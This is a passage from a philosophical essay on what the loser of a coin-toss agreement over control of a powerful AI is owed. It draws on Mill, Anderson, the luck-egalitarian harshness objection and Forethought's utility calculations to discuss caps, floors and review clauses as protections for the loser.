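Bankruptcy law allows people to lose nearly everything they own, but it usually lets them keep some basic possessions and cancels most of their remaining debts, so they can start again with their next wages. If people promise when they borrow that they will never file for bankruptcy, American courts generally refuse to enforce the promise. But a fresh start might be worth little to South. Forethought worries that people who make bad deals before advanced AI transforms the economy may be unable to earn back their wealth through work.

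A total loss is therefore milder than slavery while it lasts but harder to recover from than exile or bankruptcy. If the AI does only a few replaceable jobs, South's agreement can probably cover the loss. If South's people need the AI for most of what they do, the loss is close enough to subjection that Mill's and Anderson's arguments apply.

Mill also feared concentrated power for reasons that do not depend on who agreed to it. He thought that if the government ran the roads, banks, universities and large companies, a country would be free only in name, and that a more efficient administration would make this worse. Without criticism from equally able people outside government, the rulers themselves would sink into routine or rush into "some half-examined crudity" that appealed to one of their leaders. Mill recommended "the greatest dissemination of power consistent with efficiency". The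 compromise fits this advice better than the draw, because it would give North a partner able to challenge its plans. But this is a reason for everyone, including North, to avoid sole control, and it does not by itself give South a complaint against North.

### Leaving losers to their fate

Even if the result of the draw is binding, it may be wrong to leave South with nothing. Critics make a similar point, known as the harshness objection, against luck egalitarians, who usually deny that people are owed compensation for bad option luck. In Anderson's best-known example, an uninsured driver makes an illegal turn and causes a crash. The ambulance crew learns that he was at fault and leaves him to die by the road. On the strictest version of luck egalitarianism, which Anderson attributes to Eric Rakowski, he has no claim of justice to medical care.

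Careful people can suffer in the same way. A mother with little money may drop some insurance to buy food for her children, and then have an accident. Her choice was sensible, perhaps a duty, but the strict view leaves her to bear the loss. South is more like this mother than the driver, because preferring an average of 50 to a certain 40 was not reckless.

Many luck egalitarians would avoid such results by making insurance compulsory, to protect people from their own bad choices. Anderson replies that this amounts to telling citizens they are too stupid to run their lives. The philosopher Amy Gutmann defended the luck egalitarians, arguing that some fates are so awful that nobody deserves them, however careless they were, and that self-respecting people can vote for laws that protect them from their own thoughtlessness, as they do with seat belts.

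Anderson accepts the spirit of both points but thinks they lead away from luck egalitarianism, because they require society to guarantee particular goods. A careless driver who kills her own son in a crash may suffer far more from his death than from going without surgery on her injured leg. Society still owes her the surgery, but not compensation for her grief. On this view, the strength of South's claim does not depend on how disappointed it is. A religious community may be heartbroken that the AI does not serve its god, but its claim would be to things like medicine and enough independence to avoid domination.

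Anderson's theory mainly concerns what citizens of a democracy owe each other. Anderson mentions wider duties to relieve famine and disease but leaves the international implications aside. So if North and South are separate states, the theory supports South's claim to receive help more strongly than its claim to a share of control. But if the AI governs much of life in both countries, their people are in some ways like citizens under one government, and the case for giving South a say is stronger.

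*What Is the Point of the Harshness Objection?* (Albertsen and Nielsen, 2020) separates the several complaints that the harshness objection combines. The table adds how each would apply to South.

| What is wrong with refusing help | A luck egalitarian reply | Does the objection help South? |
|---|---|---|
| It conflicts with common intuitions | Intuitions change if an innocent pedestrian needs the same treatment as the reckless driver | Yes, if helping South does not mean neglecting someone like East |
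| The outcome is terrible | Other values, such as concern for the worst off, can require help even if justice does not | Yes, if the loss causes serious hardship |
| The loss is out of proportion to the mistake | Risk-takers can share the costs, for example through fines on dangerous driving | Not much, because South knowingly accepted an even chance of 0 |
| Refusing help fails to treat people as equals | Albertsen and Nielsen think this problem is the hardest to answer | Yes, if North could easily help and refuses because South "chose this" |

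They illustrate the difference between a terrible outcome and a disproportionate one with Bullet Bob, who plays Russian roulette for a living. His tournaments use thin bullets, which are more likely to cause severe injury than death, and eventually he loses. His injuries are terrible but proportionate to the risk he took. Even Knight's proposal to give people the expected value of their choices would leave Bob badly off, because his choice had poor prospects. The proposal would help South, whose gamble was worth 50 on average.

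Albertsen and Nielsen also quote Kristin Voigt's 2007 article on the objection, in which she suggests that its strongest source may be a desire, or even a duty, to relieve extreme suffering. Such a duty would require North to lift South out of misery, but not to make the two sides equal.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen objects that Anderson's own ideal can be harsh. He imagines a republic whose citizens are equally miserable and have equal standing. A philanthropist offers everyone a vaccination that would improve their lives. A small racial minority refuses for religious reasons, and would lose status if everybody else accepted. If equal standing is what matters, the majority seemingly ought to refuse too and stay miserable. Albertsen and Nielsen reply that Anderson mainly objects to the disrespect of refusing help that one could easily give. On that reading, North may keep some of what would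 put it ahead of South, but it must not ignore South's hospitals when the AI could help them in an afternoon.

### What the choice leaves open

Even if South is responsible for its choice, we still have to decide what should happen to it. Olsaretti (2009), in *Responsibility and the Consequences of Choice*, argues that any theory of justice needs a "principle of stakes", an account of what consequences people's choices should have. Without one, we could agree that the uninsured driver is responsible for the crash and still not know whether he should pay a fine, pay for his treatment or go without it.

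In *Making Justice Sensitive to Responsibility*, Stemplowska (2009) asks when being responsible for a disadvantage justifies leaving someone to bear it. She gives the example of workers who are late through their own fault. An employer could dismiss them, make them work twice the minutes they missed, or reduce their pay by an amount that rises with every ten minutes they are late. All these rules hold the workers responsible, but some are much harsher than others.

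Brouwer and Kloeg (2025), in *Luck egalitarianism*, describe one possible principle under which people bear whatever losses result from their choices. Other principles would limit these losses to what people deserve, or to what would be best for society. Under the first principle, South should get 0. Under either of the others, it might get 15 or 40, though its responsibility for entering the draw is the same in every case.

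North can reasonably reply that it and South wrote the stakes into their agreement, whereas the driver and his victims never discussed what should happen if things went badly. A worker who signed a contract saying that lateness would mean dismissal can hardly say that nobody had settled the consequences.

Agreement does not always decide the matter, though. English and American courts refuse to enforce some contractual penalties that are far out of proportion to the interest they protect, even when both sides agreed to them. In a later essay, Stemplowska argues that luck egalitarians need a principle for deciding which options society should cushion against disadvantage. Such a principle could let people bet their savings but require any lottery over control of a powerful AI to leave the loser with something. South would still be responsible for having entered, but a lottery that left the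 loser with 0 would not have been acceptable to offer.

A rule like this also affects the winner. *Equality, Responsibility, and the Balance of Interests* discusses the proposal to consider the interests of those who would otherwise have to rescue people before holding those people to their choices, and argues that it fits badly with the egalitarian idea that everyone should start with equal options. Still, the burden on North plainly matters. Requiring North to treat South's sick when the burden is small is much easier to defend than requiring it to abandon the aims for which it entered the draw.

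Some philosophers think society should protect people from losses that result from their choices more readily than it limits their gains. *The Symmetry of Responsibility* uses a case about twins to dispute one argument for this view. Sergio and Miguel must either enter a lottery for all of their pocket money or get none. Both enter, and Miguel wins. The paper calls his advantage unfair because refusing to enter was not a reasonable alternative. North can argue that its own win is different, since South could have had 40 without gambling. But any protection for the loser of the draw limits the winner's gain, because an AI that gives South's aims some weight no longer serves North alone.

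### Half of everything or a chance of it all

Forethought's March 2026 study of early agreements over resources after the arrival of AGI gives parties a reason to avoid such stakes. In its example, the United States and China each hold 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one will gain a decisive advantage and end with 10,000 units while the other falls to 1, and each has an even chance of winning. These figures measure resources, so they are not on the same scale as the utilities in the running example.

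Forethought assumes that each power cares about the order of magnitude of its resources. Going from 10 units to 100 is then worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Economists call this logarithmic utility, and one can calculate the value of the gamble as follows:

1. The utility of 10,000 units is log₁₀(10,000) = 4.
2. The utility of 1 unit is log₁₀(1) = 0.
3. The gamble's average utility is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.
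4. A guaranteed 100 units has the same utility, because log₁₀(100) = 2.

An equal split would give each power 5,000 units, fifty times the guaranteed 100 units that it would value the same as the gamble. Either power would prefer any guaranteed share above 1 percent to the gamble.

Forethought compares the split with an uncontrolled contest, but a coin toss for the same prizes would be worth the same 100 units. Two powers with these attitudes would therefore be foolish to hold a draw when they could divide the resources. Half the resources gives each a utility of about 3.7, 92 percent of the utility of having everything. In the running example, the compromise gives a party only 40 percent of the value of sole control, and the draw beats it only for that reason. The parties should therefore make sure that shared control is worth so little to them before they toss the coin.

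Under logarithmic utility, a total loss is also far worse than the loss in Forethought's example, where the losing power keeps 1 unit, a tenth of what it has today. If it kept only a ten-thousandth of a unit, its utility would be −4, and the gamble would be worth the same as a guaranteed 1 unit. As the loser's share approaches zero, its utility falls without limit, so no prize could justify even a small risk of losing everything.

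A party with all-or-nothing aims would reject the assumption about utility. The case for an equal split also depends on the odds. Forethought calculates that both powers would accept an equal split as long as each had at least about an 8 percent chance of winning. If one had a 99 percent chance, it would insist on about 91 percent of the resources. Some deal would still be better for both than the gamble, but the gains would be much smaller. Forethought therefore recommends making such deals early, while neither side knows who will win. North and South should also agree on protection for the loser before the toss, when both could accept it, because only the loser would want it afterwards.

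### Tests, voiding clauses, caps and floors

Forethought worries that people might make permanent deals before they are wise enough, and suggests several safeguards. A party might have to pass a test of whether it understands the stakes. A voiding clause could cancel a deal that the parties badly misjudged given what they could have known. Neither would help South, because South understood the draw and did not misjudge it.

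A cap limits how much anyone can stake, for example to 10 percent of their eventual claim on future resources. Suppose the two powers agree to split the resources equally and then toss a coin for 10 percent of each share. One ends with 5,500 units and the other with 4,500. With logarithmic utility, this gamble is worth the same as a guaranteed 4,975 units or so, slightly less than the 5,000 each started with. A cap therefore lets people survive bad decisions without anyone having to judge whether those decisions were wise.

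Caps work well for resources that people can divide. They are much less useful to parties with all-or-nothing aims. Such parties would gain little from raising their share of control from 50 to 55 percent, so a 10 percent cap would in effect abolish the draw for them.

A floor, which Forethought mentions only briefly, instead guarantees the loser a minimum. North and South could still stake most of what they want from the AI, as long as the loser kept that minimum.

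The parties could also limit how long the result lasts. Forethought points out that the 1959 Antarctic Treaty allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. But a party that has grown stronger by the time of the review can demand better terms, and after 30 years of sole control North would be far stronger than South. A promise to negotiate again would therefore do little to protect South. An automatic second draw would protect it better, if North could not cancel the draw.

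### A floor of 15

A floor works like the mutual insurance that North and South could arrange before the draw. Suppose the floor guarantees the loser 15 and lowers the winner from 100 to 85.

| Option | Winner gets | Loser gets | Average for each party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw without a floor | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Draw with a floor | 85 | 15 | 50 |
| Compromise | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Race | 60 | 0 | 30 |

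The average with the floor is 0.5 × 85 + 0.5 × 15 = 50, the same as without it. Because the utilities already include each party's attitude to risk, both parties are indifferent beforehand between a draw with the floor and one without. So South cannot say that its own preferences favoured the floor. But the floor would not have worsened North's prospects either, so North would need some other reason to insist on being able to leave South with nothing.

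Higher floors would probably take more from the winner. If every gain for the loser reduced the winner's payoff by the same amount, an equal split would give each party 50, but the compromise gives them only 40. Even a floor of 15 would make the draw no better than the compromise if it lowered the winner's payoff to 65.

The number also does not specify what the floor consists of. North could provide 15 in food and medicine while South remained completely dependent on North. Or the floor could include some power, such as a veto over how the AI operates on South's territory. Anderson would have good reason to prefer the second kind, because a well-fed person can still live at someone else's mercy. South would also find its promise easier to keep, since it would not have to trust North for everything.

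Either kind of floor, like any promise of help, needs protection from the winner. One reader of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* warned that history is full of powerful parties that broke earlier deals. Forethought suggests that rival powers could jointly build an impartial force, run by AI systems bound to enforce the terms. North and South would have to make sure that the winner's control of the shared AI did not extend to this force.

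If South has a secure floor that includes some power, it has little ground to complain that the draw took place, because it never staked everything. It can still call the gap between 85 and 15 unfair, as Cohen would, but the arguments of Mill, Rawls and Anderson no longer give it much reason to demand that North undo the result. If the floor provides only goods, South can still object to living permanently under North's control.

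The floor does not settle how North may use the AI. North could deliver everything it promised and still wrong South by breaking into its hospitals' computers. South would also have a new complaint if North cut the guaranteed support, because that would break the agreement.

The floor answers part of South's complaint about being refused help, but how much depends on the agreement's wording. Suppose an earthquake lowers South from 15 to 5. If North guaranteed a level of 15, it must make up the difference. If it promised only a fixed amount of support, it owes nothing more under the agreement, but South can still ask for help as any neighbour could.
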